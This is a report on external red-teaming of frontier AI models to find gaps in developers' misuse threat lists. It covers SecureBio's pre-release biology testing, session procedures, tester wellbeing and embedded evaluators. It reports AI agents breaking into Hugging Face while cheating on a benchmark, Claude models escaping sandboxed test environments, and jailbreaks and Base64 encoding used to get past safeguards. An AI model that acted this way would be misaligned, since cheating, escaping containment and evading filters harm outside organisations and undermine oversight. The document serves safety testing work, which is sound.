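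Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers may show users only a summary of it, or nothing. The full text can help an expert judge whether the model lacked the knowledge to give a good answer or recognised the expert's aim and held back, in which case a differently worded request might succeed. But the text is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer, and it may contain hazardous details that the answer leaves out. A developer could reasonably show it only to a few vetted specialists on the panel.

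### SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of OpenAI's flagship model that began on 26 October 2026, when SecureBio received access. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

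The testers used several variants of one checkpoint. One had its trained refusals but no biological classifiers, a "railfree" variant had neither, and others had the full protections of the production model. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the models, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. It ran tests of biological knowledge, two tests in which the model used tools to carry out long tasks, and a test of whether the model refused dangerous questions while answering harmless ones. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the variants by hand.

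The model scored far above the median human expert on knowledge tests, but not consistently above its predecessors. It scored about 61% on a virology test for which SecureBio gives an expert baseline of 21.6%. These scores exclude refused questions, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

The most important finding came from a benchmark on evading DNA suppliers' safety screening of orders. With classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first GPT-6.2 variant refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping, and SecureBio warned that such help could carry over to harmful inputs. After the interim report, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused 100% with classifiers off.

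The variants with production protections had refused every request throughout. A tester with access only to those would have reported a perfect result and missed that one of the two layers of protection was almost absent. That layer mattered because, as SecureBio notes, offenders may get round classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. The tester would also have missed the model's ability. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the same benchmark, slightly below the 72.8% of an earlier railfree model, GPT-6 Astra.

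This was mostly a test of known risks. SecureBio noticed the change in refusals because it already had a benchmark for that misuse and results from older models. Even the manual questioning, the most open-ended part of the work, concerned virology, which was already on the list of threats. SecureBio found a gap in the protections, not in the set of threat profiles. The work is a good example of why a developer should give outsiders several model variants, but a weaker example of how to find a threat nobody has thought of.

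SecureBio had eighteen days, or three working weeks, which was enough to run tests it had already built, report a fault and test the repair. It had one week with the updated configurations. SecureBio submitted its final report on a Friday and the release came the following Tuesday, so OpenAI would have had one full working day to respond to a serious new finding, unless it postponed the release.

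A new pathway would have taken much longer, because someone would have had to check it with other specialists, design a test and perhaps try part of the work in a laboratory. SecureBio's Jasper Götting says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that detecting a jump in biological abilities would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of RAND says in the same article that nobody can test the whole chain, because that would mean having someone build a weapon.

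For an earlier assessment in April 2026, SecureBio had the models for only a week. GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before release, and Ee and colleagues offered that period as a rough benchmark, though not as a rule. For finding gaps, two periods of access would work better than one. The first would be several weeks with an early model with safeguards off, when the developer can still act on unexpected findings. The second would be a shorter period with the launch candidate, to recheck everything that the early model couldn't do.

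### Hazards, leaks and test environments

Deeper access also makes accidents more harmful. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teaming can itself create information hazards, such as when a tester finds an unknown way around a model's protections. Testing a model on biology with its safeguards off creates them routinely. The developer can have the expert work on a machine it controls, keep the transcripts there and let her take away only a description of the kind of pathway she found. It should limit the most hazardous sessions to the few people who need them. A fraud investigator doesn't need a model that discusses pathogens freely. OpenAI has shown that it can switch off the biological protections separately, so presumably a developer could also leave them on and relax the others.

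A leak can also expose the model. Ee and colleagues recommend structured access, in which testers use a model through a secure connection without receiving its weights. This doesn't stop an expert from telling a competitor what an unreleased model can do, or from using early access to get ahead in her own research or business, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a separate problem. A confidentiality agreement that expires at release addresses most of these risks and barely hinders the search for gaps.

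In 2026 two developers had accidents that involved no criminal. OpenAI's internal agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of cybersecurity test environments that should have had no internet connection, and had then entered the real systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both cases. The models had tools and a task, and the barrier people were relying on was flawed or missing.

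Before the model is given access, an engineer should test the barrier by working from the environment where the model will run and trying to reach an outside address that the team owns. Practice targets should have invented names and addresses that lead nowhere, so that a mistake doesn't affect a real company. Someone should watch outgoing traffic during the session and have the authority to stop it. When an outside group runs the test on its own computers, the contract should name the person who checks all this, or each side may assume that the other has done it.

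Open-ended exploration makes containment harder because nobody knows in advance which tools the expert will want to connect to the model. The developer can start with no tools and add them one at a time, as the expert explains what each is for. A sealed environment will hide some pathways that depend on live services, but the expert can often do without those services. For example, if the fraud investigator wants to know whether the model could win a clerk's trust by email, a colleague can play the clerk.

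### Legal protection and government testing

An expert who looks for misuse has to make requests that the developer's terms of use forbid. If she does so from an ordinary account, the developer may close it or, in principle, take her to court. Proposals for a safe harbour ask developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith under published rules, and not to suspend their accounts. These promises matter most to researchers the developer hasn't invited, who are worth protecting because they may test for things the developer would never have asked anyone to test.

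A contract with an invited expert can also list the kinds of request she may make and require the developer to keep her account open and cover her legal costs if a third party sues. But a developer can't authorize anyone to commit crimes, such as breaking into another company's computers or generating sexual images of children. An expert in child protection should therefore use descriptions and past cases to study how models could be misused to make such images.

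Testers also have to worry about losing access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between AI companies and outside evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on. In a public letter signed in September 2026, more than 200 researchers asked for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A developer can meet part of this demand by promising access for a minimum period, which it may cut short only for a breach of security.

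Employees who talk to testers may also need protection. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed the cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who are unsure what they may discuss will tell testers less, so a written list of permitted topics would help both sides.

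Governments can also test models under agreements with AI companies. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to share models with NIST's AI Safety Institute before and after release. Companies had made a similar pledge to the United Kingdom's institute in 2023, with mixed results. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through. OpenAI had shared released models, but Haven was uncertain whether it had shared any before release.

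OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports ongoing work with both governments and still describes the agreements as voluntary. A developer with such an agreement could send its threat list to the government's testers along with the model.

### What came of the September 2026 pledges

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic described access comparable to an employee's, including being able to observe training and speak with staff. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, calling it "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

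Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Tom's Guide notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that some evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

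Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval of the full text. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors also allow time to fix a problem before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a newly found misuse pathway if it has an end date.

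OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They get far more access than earlier outside testers usually had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with researchers, depending on each project's needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks of access for its staff, starting in early December, to the full reasoning text of a handful of models, at least one of them internal.

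OpenAI's programme still seems to fall short of Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz (2026) reached that conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff, may redact non-public information and bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo talks to, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read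 the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The larger limitation for threat lists is that none of the four projects has the stated task of finding new ways for people to misuse a model. They mainly examine whether OpenAI's models deceive, cheat or work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. An embedded fraud investigator could do things that a visitor can't, such as comparing the threat list with the company's own records of suspended accounts and asking the monitoring team what puzzles them.

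Transluce may ask OpenAI for more access as it works, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Developers could adopt the same term immediately, even for an expert who comes for a single week. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had already shown the value of asking when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

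## Running an open-ended session

Once an expert has access to the model, the developer has to decide what to tell her, who should sit with her and what she should write down. No developer seems to have published a full procedure for finding gaps in a threat list. The procedure below combines advice from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic on related kinds of testing. It keeps the ideas an expert has before reading the developer's list separate from those she has afterwards, because nobody can tell them apart later.

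### The procedure in order

1. Brief the expert on the model but not on the list. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a briefing might cover the model's known abilities and limits, its safeguards, the interface, the priority risk areas and the way to record results. For a blind start, the developer leaves out the priority areas and describes the safeguards only in general terms, since a filter's name can give away a heading on the list. It also explains the safety rules: what she must never request, where the transcripts stay, whom to call if the model produces something hazardous, and that she may stop at any time. She then spends an hour on harmless tasks to get used to the model.

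2. Let her explore alone. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft's testers begin with the damage someone could do and work backwards to the ways of doing it. The expert can do the same by writing down a few harms from her own cases, then asking who would cause them and where that person would want help. She should also note the ideas she gives up on, because the next stage may revive them.

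3. Pair her with someone skilled at getting good work from the model. He can split a task into smaller ones, connect a tool or reword a request that produced a muddled answer, and she can tell him whether the result would be any use to an offender. They start with her abandoned ideas. He should keep his own theories about misuse to himself until they have finished hers, and ideally he will not have helped to write the list.

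4. Show her the list and ask what is missing, what is wrong and what the developer has merged. A fraud investigator might point out that one entry for "invoice fraud" covers both the criminal gang and the dishonest employee. Reading the list may also give her new ideas, so she needs some time with the model afterwards.

5. Debrief her the same day. She and a member of staff go through her notes and write up each lead in the four parts of a threat profile, leaving blank any part she doesn't know. She then has a separate conversation about how the work affected her.

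For a fraud investigator, the session might take three days: a morning of briefing and practice, a day working alone, a day with the model specialist, and a final half-day for the list and the debrief. A return visit a week or two later is worth paying for, because people often think of more after they leave.

The interviews described earlier end with the expert reading the profiles in her field. If she will also use the model, the developer should wait until the fourth stage to show her the profiles, so that she starts using the model without having seen them.

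### Whether to show the list first

An expert who starts without seeing the developer's list of misuse pathways will spend some of her time rediscovering them. Suppose she explores for twelve hours and spends eight on pathways already listed. If she had read the list first, she could have spent nearly all twelve on new ground. But she might have spent them on variations of what she had just read, and the developer would have no way of telling whether the list had steered her there.

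The eight hours aren't entirely wasted. If three experts who have never seen the list all come up with the same entry, offenders will probably think of it too. A blind start also lets the developer consult experts it wouldn't trust with the whole list.

Starting with the list makes more sense when the expert has only a few hours or is returning for a second session, or when the developer wants depth in a field it already worries about. Anthropic did something close to this in its early work on biological risks. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. Before probing the model, the company and the experts together defined which information was dangerous, how someone might combine it to cause harm, and how accurate it would have to be. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring applied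 to ordinary users.

That was a good way to find out how much a model knew about a recognised danger, and it let the experts correct the threat profiles before testing began. It couldn't show whether biology was the right place to look. A developer with enough experts can have some start without the list and give it to the others, then compare what the two groups find.

### Free exploration or light prompts

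An expert who is free to test anything may still test only a narrow range of harms. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. They also noted that vague instructions avoid steering testers towards the organiser's concerns but can produce findings with little real-world relevance.

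In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried much tighter instructions at Google DeepMind. Their 225 testers received randomly generated assignments that combined up to five elements, such as a rule for the model to break, a type of use and a group of people to target. The researchers sorted these conversations by topic, along with those from two more open-ended exercises, one run by Anthropic and one held at the DEF CON hacker conference. They concluded that open-ended instructions hadn't produced broader coverage.

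The data support a weaker conclusion. The three most common topics make up 56% of the structured conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so the structured method was, if anything, slightly narrower. But its instructions deliberately focused on hate speech and stereotypes, and its real advantage was that the researchers could choose what testers concentrated on. Weidinger and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of running a controlled experiment. They suspected that rigid instructions might hinder specialists, and suggested giving them the same elements as inspiration.

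To help the expert find gaps, the developer can prepare three packs of cards, for actors ("a relative of the victim"), tasks ("keeping someone's trust for weeks") and new abilities ("the model remembers earlier conversations"). Eight actors, ten tasks and five abilities make 400 combinations. When the expert runs out of ideas, she draws one card from each pack and returns them if they suggest nothing. The cards shouldn't name harms, because the developer would take those from the headings already in its threat model.

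Ahmad and colleagues attach questions to each area of testing, and these can serve the same purpose. For tools, they ask where browsing or running code adds to the model's basic abilities in ways that might pose risks. They say testers should help shape these questions, so the developer should let the expert rewrite them.

The expert also has to choose between exploring one idea in depth and trying many. *Red-teaming*, a practitioner's post about the work, points out that a tester who spends hours on one type of cyberattack learns nothing about others, such as fake login pages. For a threat list, breadth should come first, because an untried idea leaves no record. She can try many ideas briefly while working alone, then use the paired stage to go deeper into the three or four that worry her most.

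### A record that someone else can use

Ahmad and colleagues usually ask testers for the prompts and the model's answers, the category of the finding, a risk rating and a note on how they chose the rating. This format works well when the developer wants to turn the findings into repeatable tests. But each report covers a single conversation, and a misuse pathway may run through ten conversations, none of them alarming on its own. Ahmad and colleagues expected the format to need changing as interactions became longer and involved more tools.

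Microsoft's format is closer to a threat profile. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the system, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness that made the attack possible and the impact. The weakness entry is awkward here, because a fraudster who only asks for polite emails hasn't exploited a fault in the model. Neither format includes what the person could have done without the model.

The table shows a completed record for a lead from the fraud investigator, who suspected that a model could befriend accounts clerks by email on a large scale. All the details are invented.

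| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Session | Second day, paired; production model with access to a test mailbox |
| Actor | Small criminal group with no contacts inside the companies it targets |
| Chain of tasks | Find clerks; win their trust by email; send a false invoice; collect the money |
| Steps the model helped with | Winning trust. It kept 24 of 30 simulated friendships consistent for 40 messages |
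| Without the model | One fraudster could manage about ten friendships at once |
| Harm | Many companies each pay a false invoice |
| Transcript | Complete, with the important messages marked and the six failures included |
| Confidence | High that the model can do it; low that real clerks would keep replying |
| Source of the idea | Her own, before she saw the list |
| Who may read it | The misuse team; no hazardous details |

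In the "without the model" entry, the expert should say what she could have done unaided and, separately, what the actor could have done, because their knowledge may differ. A virologist may truthfully write that she learned nothing new from a session that would have taught a beginner a great deal.

She should also give two confidence ratings, as in the example, one for what the model does and one for whether anyone would bother to use it that way. The second is a judgement about people, which she can't check by watching the model. A single rating of "medium" would hide which one she doubts, so the developer wouldn't know which to investigate.

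The transcript should include failures, so that a reader who sees thirty successes also knows there were ninety attempts. The same request can produce different answers, so the pair should repeat an important step several times and record how often it works. A beginner's guide from Indicator, written by someone who set up a red team at Google, recommends taking brief, clear notes throughout so that testers can later reconstruct what they did. In biology and chemistry, the limits on hazardous details described earlier also apply to these notes.

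### How sessions go wrong

A common failure is for the expert to start trying to get past the model's refusals instead of looking for misuse. Getting a forbidden answer feels like an achievement, so she tries for another. Signs of this are transcripts full of the same request in different words, and notes in which she records that the model answered but not who would misuse the answer or what harm it could cause.

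A forbidden answer may be of no practical use. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that 88.5% of the models' responses scored low on actionability, meaning how directly someone could act on them. Breaking a malicious request into smaller ones produced more answers, but they were still rarely highly actionable. The tests were text-only and made little effort to get the best from the models, so a determined offender might do better. When the expert gets a forbidden answer, the model specialist should ask what the offender would do with it next. If the expert can't say, the two should move on.

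Experts also tend to focus on well-known risks. A security researcher who has read about AI-written viruses for years is likely to start there, and so is the developer. The developer can spot this by comparing the researcher's leads from the first day with the headings in its published safety framework. If they match, the model specialist should ask the researcher about her last few cases or offer her the cards.

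Mistakes are harder to notice when the writing is fluent. A plan can be well organised and use the right vocabulary but still include a step that wouldn't work. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small study of tasks related to biological weapons, in which people with access to the model did somewhat better than people without it. But even the best plan made with the model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. The expert reviewers of the model also disagreed about how much it had improved.

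Experts are most easily impressed by answers just outside their own field. A virologist can judge a claim about viruses, but she may accept a confident-sounding answer about how to buy equipment discreetly. For each step, the developer should record whether the expert could check the answer herself, and find someone else to check the steps she couldn't. Checking answers is getting harder because, as Ahmad and colleagues warn, it takes more knowledge to judge those of a more capable model.

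Experts sometimes also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a pathway after finding one error, even though an offender could have asked again or looked up the missing fact. The model specialist should give the model a fair chance to correct the error before she writes "unrealistic".

Having too few hours makes all of this worse. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, members of the public had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and mostly found harms that were quick to produce. In 2023, Anthropic thought that subject specialists and language model specialists would together need to spend more than 100 hours on a single field. Today's models are easier to use, and looking for gaps takes less time than measuring a capability thoroughly, so three days per expert is a defensible starting point, though only a guess. The session was too short if an expert is still producing good leads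 in the final hour.

### Harm to testers

A tester may have to imagine being a stalker or a child abuser and coax the model into helping. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), success in this work depends on uncovering and reviewing increasingly harmful content. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects red-teamers' reports of guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. In one study it cites, people felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

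Knowing that the other party is a machine doesn't fully protect people from distress. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The volunteers showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her. Not every tester suffers, and those in an early Anthropic exercise were mostly positive about the work.

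Pendse and colleagues borrow remedies from other professions. Actors who play disturbing characters "de-role" afterwards by doing something to mark the return to being themselves, and they talk about the part with colleagues. Similarly, a tester can use a separate computer account for the work, log out at the end of the day and talk to another tester. Social workers cope better with a varied caseload, so an expert in child protection shouldn't spend three days on a single subject. War photographers watch for their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, and cut back on work when they appear.

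There is little direct evidence that measures to protect AI testers' wellbeing work, but they cost little. Microsoft also says that testers need to be able to disengage. An expert should be able to leave without giving a reason and still receive her full fee. The developer should pay for a counsellor who doesn't report to it, and the confidentiality agreement should explicitly allow her to discuss how the work made her feel. The developer should also arrange a call about a week later, since poor sleep won't show up in a same-day debrief.

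### What AI assistants can add

An AI assistant can do much of the tedious work in a session. It can write the software that connects the model to a test mailbox, play the clerk in hundreds of simulated correspondences, draft the record from the transcript and flag duplicate leads. The fraud investigator could describe her idea in the evening and read a sample of the results in the morning.

The best-supported use of automation is to widen a search that a person has begun. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes experts who probed a model informally before a language model produced hundreds or thousands of variations on their requests. Microsoft's testers use PyRIT, an open-source program that generates variations, runs attacks automatically and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it let them cover more of the possible risks than they could by hand.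 They found AI scoring adequate for simple questions, such as whether a text contained hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they relied on human specialists.

There is much less evidence that an assistant can find a heading nobody has thought of. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight language models, in 52 configurations, could classify threats to 5G phone networks under STRIDE, an established security scheme. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough for reliable threat modelling. The study doesn't settle the question, because sorting threats into known categories is a different task from imagining new ones, and the strongest current models may do better at both.

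A developer can easily test its own assistant by removing ten entries from its list, giving the assistant the rest and a description of the model, and counting how many of the ten it proposes. The developer should remove entries that came from its own experts, because widely published risks were probably in the assistant's training data and will inflate the count.

The expert should explore on her own before seeing the assistant's suggestions. Reading them first would influence what she looks for, and many of them will come from the same public reports that shaped the developer's list. Conversations with simulated people are also poor evidence of how real people would respond. A model playing a clerk may be far more trusting than a real clerk whose job depends on not paying false invoices, so simulated conversations should always be labeled as such in the record.

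### The "security theater" objection

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. They argued that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They still thought red-teaming had some use. In all six exercises, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

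They wrote a set of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The procedure above answers many of them, since it requires the developer to state which version of the model the expert used, what instructions and tools she had, how long she spent and what she recorded. Even this much would improve on common practice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a literature review in which AI red teams, unlike many in traditional cybersecurity, reported no pre-engagement stage, when a team agrees its scope and rules.

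Some of Feffer and colleagues' questions don't fit an open-ended session. They ask which specific vulnerability the activity aims to find and how much risk is acceptable, but an expert looking for misuse that the threat model doesn't list can't name it in advance. They also ask whether someone else could reproduce the activity. Another team could repeat the fraud investigator's thirty simulated friendships to see whether it got similar results, but it couldn't reproduce how she came up with the idea, and a different investigator might have thought of something else.

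The procedure therefore can't give the assurance that regulators and the public may want. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) explains that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. The same is true of gaps in a list, so a developer can't say that the experts confirmed its list was complete. It can truthfully say, for example, that five named kinds of expert spent three days each with the model and found eleven leads, and it can publish what it did about them.

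No session can answer the part of the objection about what happens next. None of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold the model, and Feffer and colleagues observe that outside teams are more likely to recommend withholding a model but often have no power to do it. An expert who finds a gap is in the same position. Before she arrives, the developer should name an employee who must answer each of her leads in writing by a fixed date, and should promise to send her the answers.

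## What outside experts have found, and what they missed

The argument for consulting outside experts rests on a small number of documented cases. Those from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, because the models involved could do much less than current ones. Sometimes a finding describes an actor, a chain of tasks or a harm that the developer had never considered, so the developer has to change its list of threat profiles. More often, the misuse was already on the list and someone got past the protection against it, so the developer only has to repair the protection.

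### A drug company and an invitation, 2021–2022

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that designs medicines with AI, to speak at a conference on science and arms control about how someone could misuse such technology. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by the company's chief executive, reproduces the start of a 2022 commentary on the subject by Urbina and his co-authors. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, even though they had worked on projects involving Ebola and neurotoxins.

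To prepare the talk, the researchers tried the misuse on their own server, using software they had built to find new medicines. In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the company predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in cancer research, correctly notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the new molecules were toxic.

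The outsiders in this case never used the model. They supplied a topic for a talk, and the company's staff did the rest of the work in their own time. The threat was new to the company but not to Spiez Laboratory, whose organisers choose speakers because their research might affect arms-control treaties. The case is therefore good evidence for questioning a developer's staff, and for the kind of interview described earlier, but it provides little evidence about the value of giving outside experts access to the model.

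Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) describe the organisers' perspective in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. They write that an invitation often prompts speakers to think about misuse beforehand, and that the question "What harm could your research do?" led many participants to see their work differently. They don't say how many speakers thought about misuse and found nothing.

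Brackmann and colleagues also doubt that the new entry added much risk, because someone who wants a chemical weapon would find it easier to make a known one than to develop a new one. They recall earlier fears at the conference that 3D printing would let weapon-makers get around export controls on equipment. The technology has not developed that way. Experts can list a threat that later deserves a lower place, and the conference catches this by revisiting old topics.

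The main change afterwards was in what people published. According to Ekins, the company left out details of its method, Spiez Laboratory checked the text, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. He recommends that companies control access to their models and train their scientists to recognise possible misuse, and he still asks whether anyone should have done the work at all. Specialists had paid less attention to this field than to biology and very powerful AI, which, according to *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, had drawn most of the concern over the previous two decades.

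### OpenAI's outside testers, 2022–2024

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe several of the testers' findings and how the company responded. They refer readers to the system cards, the safety documents OpenAI publishes with its models, for details of each exercise.

For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI prioritized testers who knew about the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and models that act independently or seek power. Testers discovered that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in formats like Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters and digits. Base64 is only loosely encryption, because anyone can reverse it. OpenAI then built further evaluations of whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

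This ability was surprising, but it wasn't yet a threat profile because no actor or harm had been identified. A security researcher could have supplied both, such as a user who disguises a forbidden request so that a keyword filter misses it. The finding would then have been a gap in a safeguard. If the worry was instead that models might pass each other messages that people couldn't read, it wouldn't have been misuse.

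GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, mentioned earlier, is harder to classify. Ahmad and colleagues give it as their example of a "novel risk", but they also treat it as a fault in the product, since the assistant was supposed to keep to its preset voices. Nobody had asked the model to copy anyone, so there was no offender. The finding is still relevant to fraud, because a model that copies a voice by accident may be able to do so on request. The harms OpenAI connects with the finding, fraud and impersonation, were already familiar, but the testers added evidence about an ability that an existing profile depended on.

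OpenAI responded by building protections and tests that detect when the model departs from its reference voice. For a purpose unrelated to the original finding, it also reused the testers' recordings, which contained many voices and accents, to check the model's performance and refusals across different speakers.

The clearest examples of safeguard failures come from image generators. Testers of DALL-E 2 found that "visual synonyms" could get past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. In 2023, open-ended red-teaming of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps involving images that could be used for misinformation, sexually explicit content and images of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used another GPT-4 program to check that the system refused or rewrote each bad request.

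OpenAI chose the DALL-E 3 testers partly for their experience with misinformation, and the problems they found involved misinformation. The testing was open-ended and unscripted, but the choice of testers had already narrowed what they were likely to notice. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test and that outsiders help to specify or broaden those areas, but in the cases they describe, outsiders did much more specifying than broadening.

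### Biologists and chatbots, 2025–2026

David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for its developer in the summer of 2025. According to the New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the chatbot's answers explained how someone could make a known pathogen harder to treat and went on to cover planning an attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, and there is no public record of how many hours he spent testing or which version of the model he used.

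Developers had listed biological weapons as a threat long before Relman's remark. At least at OpenAI, attack planning was listed too, since Ahmad and colleagues included it in 2024 among the topics that testers might examine. Relman's remark therefore bears on the actor in an existing profile rather than adding a new category of threat. The chain of tasks in a profile usually assumes that the offender knows what to ask at each step. If the model suggests the next step unprompted, someone with less knowledge might get further than the developer assumed.

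Relman couldn't have reported this in an interview, so it is the best evidence in the record for open-ended access. But it rests on his account alone, and he can't name the product. He said the company added some protections after his tests and that he thought they were insufficient. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it also rewrote the profile.

Other scientists showed the newspaper more than a dozen conversations, including some with publicly available chatbots. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist, and often as a scientist interested in viruses. His transcripts include help with later stages of an attack as well as laboratory work, and some concern harm to farming rather than to people.

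The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios of Mount Sinai doubted that an amateur could make a virus at all, but he too was concerned about experienced people using AI. A threat model built only around beginners would leave out the experienced people who worry both Kuhn and Palacios.

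Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disagreed with the scientists about how serious this was, and all said the conversations didn't contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had judged the information in Esvelt's chats, which came from an older model, to be publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI said that one of the examples did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do harm in the real world. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act.

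Sanderford's distinction is sound, and trials that measure how much models help people are a better test than reading transcripts. The argument that the information is already public is weaker. Even if every fact in an answer is on the internet, a model can save an offender the work of finding the facts, putting them in order and noticing which ones are missing. Relman's complaint was about the last of these. But the newspaper rightly withheld the hazardous details, so its readers can't judge whether these answers would have saved anyone much work.

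Google said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted its filters so that Claude refused to discuss one threat to agriculture. When reporters asked about the same microbe, Claude refused but suggested switching to an earlier version. Sanderford said the suggestion was deliberate, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information, but the earlier version answered the reporters in detail.

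In 2023, Esvelt used ChatGPT's advice to prepare a demonstration about a dangerous virus, and a colleague took it to a meeting at the White House. Nearly three years later, reporters used a standard method of bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards to get it to discuss details of the same virus. An expert had identified the threat years earlier, so the remaining weakness was in the safeguards.

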